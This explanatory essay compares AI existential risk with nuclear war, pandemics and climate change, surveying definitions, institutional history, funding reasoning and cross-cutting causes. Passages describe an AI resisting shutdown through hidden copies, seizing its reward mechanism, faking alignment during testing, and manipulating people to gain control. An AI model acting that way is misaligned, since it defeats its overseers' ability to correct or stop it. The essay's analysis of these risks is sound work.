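# Should AI Risk Be Treated Separately from Other Existential Risks?

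## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a separate problem?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some people who study these dangers treat AI as one among several, while others think it needs its own researchers, money and institutions.

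The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, is compatible with both views. It asks the world to make reducing the danger of extinction from AI a priority, alongside "other societal-scale risks", and gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories came from older fields of risk, among them Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

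The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk calls pandemics and nuclear war "other" risks, which places AI in the same class. A government that accepted the statement could therefore give AI to whatever office already handles those risks. Yet the statement asks for action only on AI, and the Center works on nothing else. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also called for institutions to be set up early enough that AI risks "don't catch us off guard", and for the same level of effort that the world has given to nuclear danger. The headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". But the statement people signed makes no claim about institutions or the relative size of the risks, so a signatory could consistently think AI is far less or far more dangerous than nuclear war, and could oppose every proposed new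 institution.

### The terms

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and classed a risk as existential if it was both global and terminal. He considered a world war with conventional weapons global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

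The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) refers to the extinction of humanity or the destruction of its potential, whereas Bostrom's earlier definition refers to intelligent life from Earth. The two definitions give the same result for an asteroid, but they might not for AI. If AI systems killed everyone and survived, intelligent life from Earth would still exist, so Bostrom's definition would count the event as an existential catastrophe only if those systems fell far short of what intelligent life could have become. The 2017 definition would count human extinction as an existential catastrophe regardless of what came after it.

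A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not recovery is possible. There is no agreed threshold for how large the harm must be. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, includes a disaster that kills 10 million people, excludes one that kills 10,000, and doesn't say where between them the线 threshold lies. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the 10 million figure with the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold of a tenth of the world's population, which is now about 800 million people, or eighty times as many.

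A hazard can be catastrophic without being existential. The Global Priorities Project cites a model of a nuclear exchange with 4,000 weapons, in which temperatures fall by around 8°C and nobody can grow food for four or five years. Some people might survive in Australia and New Zealand. That would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but an existential one only if the survivors died out or never rebuilt.

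A risk factor is a condition, such as war between great powers, that raises the chance of catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) has a similar category, hazardous social conditions, which includes unsafe races to develop AI and the economic displacement of humans. An event can be both a catastrophe and a risk factor. For example, a pandemic from which humanity recovered might leave societies less able to withstand the next shock.

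"AI risk" means the risk that advanced AI causes a global or existential catastrophe, which it could do in three ways. The one that gets the most attention is loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people can no longer correct. Bostrom illustrated this with a superintelligent machine whose makers ask it to solve a mathematical problem. The machine converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

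Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to do great harm. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, the system had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

The remaining route is structural damage, where nobody intends the harm and no single system has to malfunction. Armies under pressure from rivals might automate their weapons so far that an accident could grow into a war before anyone could step in. Companies might hand over work to AI until the economy could not run without it. Hendrycks and colleagues classify these cases as an AI race. They also list accidents inside the organisations that build AI, such as the leak or theft of a dangerous model, though such an accident would cause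 harm through misuse or loss of control.

Some of these routes are more clearly AI risks than others. Loss of control is an AI risk more or less by definition, but misuse is harder to classify. If terrorists designed a pathogen with an AI system's help, the result would be an engineered pandemic as much as an AI catastrophe, and the first remedy that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for malicious use is better biosecurity. So anyone who wants AI risk handled separately has to specify what they count as AI risk.

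### Three questions

"Separate" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together:

- Is AI risk a different *kind* of risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, for instance because the source of danger might itself resist correction?
- Should it have its own researchers and institutions?
- Should it have its own budget, and how large?

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without answering yes to the others. Asteroids are a good test case because they provoke little argument. Bostrom called the danger from them real but very small, and named NASA's Near Earth Asteroid Tracking Program among the cheap measures worth funding. The programme is separate because finding asteroids takes telescopes and orbital mechanics, which are no use against a virus. It doesn't depend on any theory that asteroids are a special sort of threat.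 This is a strong case for separate institutions, but the danger is too small to make a strong case for a large budget.

In the same paper, however, Bostrom treated superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as different in kind from other risks. Unlike a warhead or a pathogen, it would help to reduce the other risks if it went well, for example by speeding up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Developing nanotechnology first, he thought, would do little to make superintelligence safer. But he didn't conclude that AI needed a field of its own. He mainly recommended more research on existential risks as a group and a shared framework for international action.

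Someone can also want dedicated research without making any claim about funding. Critch and Krueger examine how each of twenty-nine directions for technical AI research might help humanity survive. They state explicitly that they are not arguing that an AI catastrophe is likely, or that preventing one should override other ethical priorities.

Listing AI as an existential risk doesn't necessarily mean devoting resources to it. The Global Priorities Project included AI among the seven entries in its survey of existential risks, but none of the three proposals it recommended was specific to AI. It chose them from more than 100, with the help of over 50 researchers and policymakers. The three were governance for research into cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and general support for reducing existential risk. This is weak evidence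 about how large the project thought AI risk was, since it judged proposals on how easy progress would be as well as on their likely impact. A good diplomatic proposal on AI may have been hard to find in 2017.

The three questions are linked to some extent. If AI risk is different in kind, experts on other risks will probably know less that is useful about it, which is a reason for dedicated staff. But that argument depends on how far skills and remedies carry over from one risk to another, and the asteroid case shows that they can fail to carry over for ordinary reasons. The budget question depends instead on what additional money would achieve. A foundation could spend four-fifths of its existential-risk money on AI through one general office whose staff also handled pandemics.

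For the budget question, many funders use a rule of thumb that multiplies three factors to estimate the value of a little extra money. *Importance* is the size of the problem, *tractability* is how much of it a given proportional increase in effort would solve, and *neglectedness* is how little effort it already receives. In an invented example, risk A has a 4% chance of causing existential catastrophe and receives $200 million a year, and 10% more effort would remove a hundredth of the danger. Risk B has a 1% chance and receives $2 billion, and 10% more effort would remove a fiftieth. An extra $20 million raises spending on A by 10% and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. The same sum raises spending on B by only 1% and cuts the chance by about 0.002 points. The money does twenty times as much good on A, because A is four times as important, half as tractable and ten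 times as neglected. This advantage shrinks as A's budget grows and, if tractability stayed the same, would disappear once A received $4 billion a year.

The rule requires a common scale for all the risks, so even a funder who ends up giving everything to AI must first compare it with the other risks.

### Where the two approaches came from

The habit of grouping the risks is older, though its oldest institution began with nuclear weapons alone and widened its scope as the number of threats rose. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the habit to scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. Two years later its cover carried the Doomsday Clock, whose hands show how close humanity is to destroying itself. For decades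 the clock tracked mainly nuclear danger. The *Bulletin* formally added climate change in 2007 and has since added disruptive technologies, including AI.

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the grouped approach its vocabulary and an influential list of risks. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth among the ways that intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. It follows the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in, and comes just before a genetically engineered pathogen. Bostrom tried to order the risks roughly by probability, but he offered the ranking as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim.

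Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks (Bloom, Pace and colleagues, *Existential risk*). *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) then brought together 25 experts and covered general AI alongside nuclear war, global warming, biological weapons and totalitarianism. The Future of Humanity Institute gave both scientific and practical reasons for treating these risks as one field. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere, and the same biases distort people's judgement of many different risks. Attention is also scarce, so somebody has to compare the risks to decide how to divide it.

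The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk followed at Cambridge in 2012. Later work developed the grouping further. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) was an attempt to show how the risks relate to one another. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classified dangers by how they begin, how they reach global scale and how they reach everyone, with no separate category for AI.

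The dedicated approach developed alongside this, and some people took part in both. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also wrote for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. A review of the book highlights his chapter on the biases that lead people to underestimate global risks of every kind.

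In the following decade the field produced research agendas about AI alone. Critch and Krueger compare five of them, from the institute's own *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* in 2014 to work on reward modelling in 2018. Yet as late as 2020, they knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One reason they give is that most of the relevant work also applies to smaller safety problems in existing systems, so researchers tended to explain it in those terms. In practice, researchers who separated AI from the other existential risks often moved closer to mainstream computer science. Governments also began to treat AI separately in 2023, when Britain and the United States each established an AI safety institute.

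## How does AI risk differ from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

The 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* covers these dangers together and includes an early, detailed case for setting AI apart. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered an AI system good enough at AI research to improve itself. Each improvement might make the next one easier, and the system might far surpass human ability in weeks. People could then no longer count on monitoring it, rewriting it or threatening it with force. He thought the one indispensable protection was a system that doesn't want to hurt people, which he called Friendly AI.

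Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the comparison in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* (2025), on the website for their 2025 book. They accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, but they think AI is unusual because so many people are paid to make it more capable, and because it brings wealth and power until it kills everyone.

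Both works are mainly about loss of control. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, argues in *ASI existential risk* that this is the wrong emphasis. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, along with how much easier it would make building other dangerous technologies. In his view, people who dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue machine implausible are making a mistake. In an earlier essay, Nielsen (2024) described AI as one case of a recurring challenge that also includes climate change and genetic engineering. If he is right, several of the claimed differences matter less, because they apply only to systems that escape control.

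### Working around defences

Yudkowsky wrote that "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security." He told designers not to rely on a button that rewards the system for good behaviour, since a smarter system could seize the button. The same reasoning applies to the off switch. According to Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, many copies of the AI would run in the cloud, so it wouldn't be clear what to unplug, and a superintelligent system would have planned for attempts to shut it down.

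Adaptation alone does not distinguish AI from other risks. States with nuclear weapons study one another's defences and design ways around them, and viruses evolve resistance to drugs. Critch and Krueger point out that a virus can kill an organism far more intelligent than itself because it only has to get past the immune system. They suggest that an AI system that copied itself fast enough might overwhelm civilisation in a similar way, without being generally smarter than people.

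The remaining difference is that the safeguards on a misaligned AI system would have to withstand the system itself, which might understand them better than its makers do. A lock on a warhead only has to withstand thieves. Deterrence may not carry over either. It works between nuclear states because each has cities and leaders that the other can threaten, whereas a system with many hidden copies might have little that anyone could threaten. This would be a difference in kind, but it depends on AI becoming capable enough to outwit its overseers, and it applies only to loss of control. If terrorists misuse an obedient system, the adversary is human, as in bioterrorism.

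Competition between governments is more familiar. Shulman (2011) observed that a lead in AI might give a state an overwhelming military advantage, which would encourage an arms race even if every government preferred to go slowly.

### Profit and the unknown threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares note that investors aren't putting tens of billions of dollars into superviruses, and that nobody pays supervirus engineers the millions a year that some AI researchers earn. They ask readers to imagine that nuclear power plants became more profitable as their uranium became more enriched, until at some unknown level they ignited the atmosphere. In this scenario, half a dozen companies are enriching uranium as fast as they can, each saying it would rather take part than watch.

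The claim that the world is spending "a significant fraction" of its economy on making AI more capable is overstated. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so even a trillion dollars would be less than 1%. The comparison with superviruses is also uneven, because it sets all investment in AI against only the weaponised part of biology. Biotechnology as a whole attracts a lot of private money too. Bostrom (2009) thought its advances might allow someone to design a virus as contagious as influenza and as lethal as HIV.

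The stronger part of their argument is that greater AI capability is both what customers pay for and what eventually kills people, so the profitable product can't be separated from the dangerous one. They say that power plants, by contrast, are a very different technology from bombs, and a company can sell vaccines without making pathogens deadlier. That separation isn't perfect, since plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also make material for weapons. Someone who thinks developers can sell very capable systems while keeping them under control will reject the claim about AI, so the argument depends on how hard the control problem is.

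Climate change is a closer match because fossil fuel companies profit from the product that causes the harm, and if one company stops selling, the rest of the problem remains. So the role of profit doesn't make AI unique. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the threshold, AI would come with much less warning than climate change. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming that scientists can measure, and people suffer losses well before the worst outcomes, although sudden shifts in the climate are possible too. If AI instead caused harm through the gradual structural damage described earlier, it would look a lot more like climate change.

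Another difference in the 2008 chapter has weakened with time. Yudkowsky wrote that a nuclear programme needs large, visible installations such as centrifuges, whereas only missing knowledge separated humanity from dangerous AI, since the raw materials were already in watches and dishwashers. But developers have since trained the most capable systems in huge data centres full of specialised chips. For now, these are a bottleneck somewhat like enriched uranium, and regulators can count and inspect them. Yudkowsky did acknowledge that better hardware reduces the understanding a builder needs, and that governments might control a small number of very expensive computers. He doubted that such controls would last, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop", and he could still turn out to be right.

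### Help against the other risks

Other writers share the view in Bostrom's 2002 paper that AI could reduce the other risks. Critch and Krueger suggest that safe, powerful systems could automate many preventive measures, and Yudkowsky argues that success with Friendly AI should help solve nearly any other problem.

Like Bostrom, he concluded that humanity should face advanced AI before advanced nanotechnology. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of each, but that safe AI would raise the chance of surviving nanotechnology to 99%. If AI comes first, the chance of surviving both is 0.80 × 0.99, or about 79%. If nanotechnology comes first and does nothing to make AI safer, the chance is 0.80 × 0.80, or 64%.

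The result can reverse if waiting gives people time to make AI safer. Suppose humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving AI if it comes first, and a 70% chance if it comes later. The overall chance of survival is then 0.50 × 0.99, or about 50%, if AI comes first, and 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%, if nanotechnology does. Yudkowsky stated his preference on the condition that all else is equal, which it isn't in this example. Nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases already exist, so AI can't come before them. Safe AI could only reduce whatever danger remained from them when it arrived.

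Like AI, other dangerous technologies have benefits. Biotechnology produces vaccines, and nuclear power can replace coal. AI's benefits are broader, but how much broader is uncertain. A system well short of superintelligence might speed up vaccine design. It is harder to see how greater intelligence would make two nuclear rivals trust each other. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor* also treats combining AI with nuclear weapons as a possible source of catastrophe in its own right.

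Because AI has such broad benefits, restricting it also means giving up more. Governments could ban biological weapons without giving up medicine, because the weapons had few other uses. A strict limit on AI capabilities might delay medical treatments and cheaper energy along with the dangerous systems. The difference from fossil fuels is smaller, since they also support much of the economy.

### Whether there is a second attempt

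Yudkowsky thought the first AI system to pass some threshold of ability might determine what happens to everyone. A system that was hostile or indifferent to people could kill them, while a friendly one could prevent anyone from building a hostile one. Somebody would therefore have to build a friendly system on the first try, before anyone else built an AI system to a lower standard.

He developed the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), using the Mars Observer as one example. The $813 million probe flew for 330 days and then lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit, and nobody could go out and repair it. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve and built up in the feed lines, causing an explosion when the engine restarted.

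Nobody gets another chance to prevent an existential catastrophe after it happens, whatever its cause. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one reader asked whether there was any extinction problem that people would get more than one shot at solving. Another proposed a narrower test, under which a try is critical only if making it is likely to prevent further tries. Deflecting an asteroid usually wouldn't meet this test, because if astronomers see the asteroid early enough, a space agency can launch a mission, watch it fail and launch another before the impact. A shield close to Earth that nobody could test before the impact would be a critical try.

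The more useful question is how much people can learn beforehand. The same discussion quotes replies to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky from three AI researchers, Paul Christiano, Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith. Christiano expected experiments and trial and error to teach developers a lot about making AI safe. Marks thought that AI systems might try to deceive people before they could do it well, and Carlsmith noted that developers can still learn from failures that don't kill everyone. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that Yudkowsky had never denied any of this, and that his question was whether developers would learn enough. France, for example, had the whole of the First World War to learn from when it built the Maginot Line, but it still fell in 1940.

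Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter illustrates why early success with AI might mislead, using a story he warned may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified every photograph in a set it hadn't seen before. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers' photographs of tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and those of empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, an AI system that behaved well while it was weaker than its makers might fail once it was stronger, because it had only been tested while it was weaker.

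The post doesn't settle how much such lessons carry over to AI, and one commenter complained that none of its arguments could. The length of the learning period also matters. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, another essay about AI risk, guessed that three years of working with near-human systems would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Nobody has rehearsed a full nuclear exchange either, but generals and diplomats can study crises such as the one over Cuba in 1962. Epidemiologists can learn from many smaller outbreaks that resemble a large one. Warming is difficult to reverse, but governments can adjust their policies over decades as the evidence comes in.

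### Survivors

A refuge with enough food can help a small group outlast a nuclear war or some epidemics, because soot eventually falls out of the sky and some epidemics end when too few people are left to infect. Some people in Australia and New Zealand might therefore survive the nuclear exchange described earlier. Shelter is less useful against climate change, which lasts for centuries, but people can still move, store food and change their crops.

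Critch and Krueger explain why shelters might fail against AI. They call a system *prepotent* if its deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, while machines can already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. Any one way of making the planet uninhabitable might be unlikely, but there are many, and a system that kept changing the planet would be likely to hit upon one. Survivors couldn't just stay in a bunker until the changes ended.

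Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, because most planets would kill a human visitor. Companies, however, select systems for their usefulness to people, which might rule out many of the worst ones, but not all. Critch and Krueger accept that the odds depend on how much care developers take, but they don't say how much would be enough.

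A complete and lasting loss of control over AI therefore differs greatly from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but lesser AI disasters differ little from them. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down power and transport, for example, stored food would save lives, as it would after a nuclear strike.

### The state of the science

Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that it would sustain a chain reaction once it was between 56 and 57 layers of graphite and uranium high. A reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, is above 1, and dies out if *k* is below 1. The reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was controllable only because a few neutrons arrive late. Without that delay, Yudkowsky notes, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

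Yudkowsky used the pile as an analogy for AI that improves itself, where a small change in how many further improvements each improvement triggers could decide whether progress fades or accelerates. AI companies, however, have no agreed equivalent of *k* that they can calculate before training a system, so they cannot know how close the system is to the threshold.

In the next chapter of the same book, the physicist Frank Wilczek says that ordinary safety engineering works where engineers understand the physics and can at least foresee the scope of what might go wrong, even though bridges still collapse. Before the first atomic test, Fermi considered whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and concluded correctly that it wouldn't. Physicists have made similar checks for particle colliders. Two protons colliding in the Large Hadron Collider carry less energy than a dried pea gains by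 falling a centimetre. If they somehow formed a tiny black hole, theory predicts that it would decay within about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds.

Not every part of the other fields is well understood. Wilczek noted that not everyone accepted the calculations for nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, and no physical theory predicts whether a president will launch. A good theory also doesn't guarantee safety. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2026 post, at least two people had worked out in classified reports how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode, but the authorities thought the repair was too expensive. They relied on a written rule instead, and the control panel didn't show the operators the figure they needed to follow it.

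Historical records help us estimate some risks. Critch and Krueger calculate that 10,000 years without a natural extinction imply at most about a 1% chance of one in the next century, if nature hasn't changed much. No such record exists for advanced AI, or for a pandemic engineered to kill as many people as possible. The immaturity of AI science is therefore a difference of degree, and further research could reduce it.

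| Feature | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to defences | Possibly by planning, even against its own safeguards | States adapt; weapons don't | Pathogens evolve; attackers plan | No |
| Profit adds to the hazard | Yes | Mostly government spending | Partly, through biotechnology | Yes |
| The technology helps against other risks | Potentially many | Little, apart from nuclear power | Mainly disease | Little |
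| Earlier evidence | Weaker systems, which may mislead | Tests and crises, but no full exchange | Many smaller outbreaks | Continuous measurement |
| Shelters and food stocks help | Not after a lasting loss of control | Yes | Yes, with isolation | In part |
| Science of the hazard | No agreed way to find the threshold | Good on physics, weak on decisions | Better for natural than engineered outbreaks | Good on warming, weaker on extremes |

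Only two of these differences seem to be differences in kind, and both concern loss of control. Safeguards must hold against the same system they protect people from, and survivors can't outlast the danger. AI's possible benefits are also unusually broad, but other technologies help as well as harm.

### Skills and evidence for work on AI risk

Preventing loss of control requires knowing how machine-learning systems work, which neither epidemiology nor arms control teaches. For the case of one person and one system, Critch and Krueger divide the problem into understanding the system, instructing it, and controlling it if it malfunctions. Their examples include explaining how a system reaches its decisions, getting it to report its confidence accurately, and shutting it down safely. They also include work on how multiple systems behave together, because companies will copy any useful system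 many times. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post placed much of their remaining hope in tools for reading a system's internal workings, which might catch a critical failure while people could still correct it.

Evidence about AI risk is hard to gather for an unusual reason, which is that an AI system might behave better because it is being tested. A vaccine trial can be too small or badly designed, but the virus can't change its behaviour in response to the trial. In *deceptive alignment*, a system behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue different goals later. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* asks how likely this is, how anyone could detect it, and how to reduce the danger. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence on any of these questions, so researchers need methods that don't depend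 on behaviour alone.

Researchers also need to know when results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. Critch and Krueger warn that a method which works today and fails later could give people a false sense of security. Researchers could study this by developing a safety method on a small system, predicting how well it will work unchanged on a larger one, and then testing it there. Repeatedly wrong predictions would support Yudkowsky's pessimism about learning in advance, while repeatedly accurate ones would count against it, though less so for systems far beyond any yet tested.

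Reducing much of the rest of AI risk requires people from the older fields. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* identifies several dozen ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and concludes that no single simple strategy would prevent them all. In one of these, bioterrorists use narrow AI, and a specialist in disease surveillance would be more useful against them than most AI researchers. A treaty to slow a military AI race would need experienced arms-control negotiators, working with AI researchers who could tell them what inspectors should measure.

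## What do the risks share, and what is lost by studying AI alone?

An AI system would need a physical means to kill large numbers of people, such as a pathogen, a weapon or a failing power grid. Specialists outside AI already study most of these. Supporters of an integrated approach, in which the same researchers or institutions work on several catastrophic risks together, start from this overlap. They add that the risks share causes and that some defences work against more than one of them.

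### AI catastrophes that run through other hazards

RAND, an American research institute that had assessed AI alongside five other hazards in 2024, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) that the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), each of which might kill billions of people. This is a very demanding test, because even a disease that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave about 800,000 people alive.

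In passages that The Sociable quotes, the team concluded that extinction wasn't plausible in any of the three cases unless someone deliberately tried to cause it. Geoengineering came closest to disproving their hypothesis. A determined actor could mass-produce gases with an extreme warming effect until the Earth was too hot to live on, which the team called "a true extinction threat". But they couldn't say how AI would be instrumental in this.

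ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that Vermeer thought an AI system could cause extinction only if it aimed to do so, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept running without people to maintain it.

These findings partly support the integrated approach. The gases would be just as dangerous if a human group made them, so inspecting the factories would protect people whether or not AI becomes a threat. The study is weaker evidence that an AI catastrophe would have to take one of these routes, because the team chose the three hazards in advance. It also considered only extinction, so it left out a permanent AI takeover that some people survived.

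*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls RAND's conclusion vastly overconfident. It suggests that an AI system might hack the media and manipulate people's beliefs until they stopped resisting, or take money from banks and hire people to do what it needed. The reply concedes that this is speculative and that calculations could do little to settle it. But persuasion and hired help would do much to meet two of RAND's four requirements, so the disagreement is partly about how hard those requirements are to meet.

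*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* was a 2023 entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large American funder. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The essay estimates a 12% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. Loss of control contributes 5.7 percentage points and everything else contributes 6.0, including nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely or worse. These figures are the authors' judgement.

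They began with predictions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that the world's population would fall by at least a tenth within some five-year period before 2100, and a 46% chance that, if a global catastrophe happened, AI would be the cause. Multiplying the two gives 17%. The authors divided this by 65%, their figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and got 26% for an AI-related global catastrophe given AGI. The division assumes that AI causes no such catastrophe unless AGI arrives by 2070, so on their own figures 26% is probably too high.

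They then drew a tree of sixteen scenarios that varied in how intense competition was, how fast AI improved, whether one system or several dominated, and whether the systems shared human aims. For each scenario, they guessed how often a catastrophe would involve loss of control and how often it would be permanent. By these guesses, loss of control accounted for only 35% of catastrophes, but about 63% of those were permanent, compared with about 35% of the others. The two routes therefore led to almost equal numbers of permanent catastrophes.

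The authors used single figures rather than ranges, and they said they hadn't had time to test their claims rigorously. The result depends heavily on how often people recover. If every loss of control were permanent, loss of control would contribute 9.1 points and the other routes would still make up two-fifths of the total. If only a tenth of the other catastrophes were permanent, they would contribute 1.7 points. The authors also counted mixed cases, such as an uncontrolled system that provokes a nuclear war, as loss of control, so other hazards would be involved more often than the even split suggests.

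They recommended that Open Philanthropy look into nuclear policies that give leaders more time to decide whether to launch, and into limits on using AI for research that could produce dangerous pathogens. Both would be useful even if the 12% figure were badly wrong.

### Shared causes

In the scenarios so far, AI uses or worsens a particular hazard. It might also leave societies too weak to cope with whatever happens next. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and wear away society's ability to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes a permanent collapse. In the more familiar *decisive* risk, a sudden large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills everyone or causes a decline from which humanity can't recover.

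Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Fabricated videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. Because nobody trusts official information, governments can't restore order or coordinate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

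No single system in the story is powerful enough to take over the world, and the trigger doesn't have to be AI. A severe solar storm could also shut down power grids, and might have the same effect on a society that was already that fragile. Someone studying only AI, or only solar storms, could easily underestimate the danger.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent. The world recovered from most of the disruption, and the same connections carried vaccines and money. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate how disruptions interact and to look for warning signs that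 a society is near a critical threshold. Until they find some, it will be hard to say whether a given problem is adding to existential risk or is an ordinary social harm.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue, more modestly, that AI already in use could make other existential catastrophes more likely, even if nobody ever builds AGI.

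One of their causal chains begins with advertising. Search engines and social media companies earn more when people spend longer on their sites, so they train recommendation systems to hold attention. These systems favour material that makes people angry and show users more of what they already believe. False claims spread easily in such conditions, and some governments spread them deliberately. As people lose trust in the authorities, more of them refuse vaccines or ignore quarantine rules. A dangerous new virus then infects more people than it otherwise would have, and an outbreak that governments might have contained becomes a global catastrophe.

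The evidence is weaker for the later steps in the chain. Conspiracy theories about vaccines spread on social media during COVID-19, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much the algorithms contributed or how many people died as a result. Rumours about vaccines are also much older than social media. The final step, from a badly handled pandemic to an existential catastrophe, hasn't happened, so there is no record to learn from.

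Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think tension between states may be the most important effect of AI that they discuss. An AI arms race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, make a nuclear first strike more likely, encourage work on biological weapons and distract from other dangers. By their count, such tension affects five of six sources of existential risk. They call this conclusion highly uncertain, and they reached it by following the arrows in a diagram that gives no probabilities. It still suggests that a diplomat who eased relations between the United States and China would reduce several risks at once, and that an organisation working only on AI would see just part of the benefit.

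Studying AI alone could also lead someone to recommend a measure that makes another risk worse. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) gives the example of AI surveillance. It might catch a group engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal where a nuclear power hides its missiles. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on each side knowing that it couldn't destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike. If surveillance removed that assurance, a programme to prevent pandemics could make nuclear war more likely.

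Liu and colleagues express risk as a product:

*existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure*

A hazard is a source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, and exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness. Work on the hazard alone doesn't reduce vulnerability or exposure. One worry is that a simple technical measure, such as subsidising AI safety research, might give politicians an excuse to avoid harder changes to institutions. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have also criticised the field for relying on too narrow a set of ideas.

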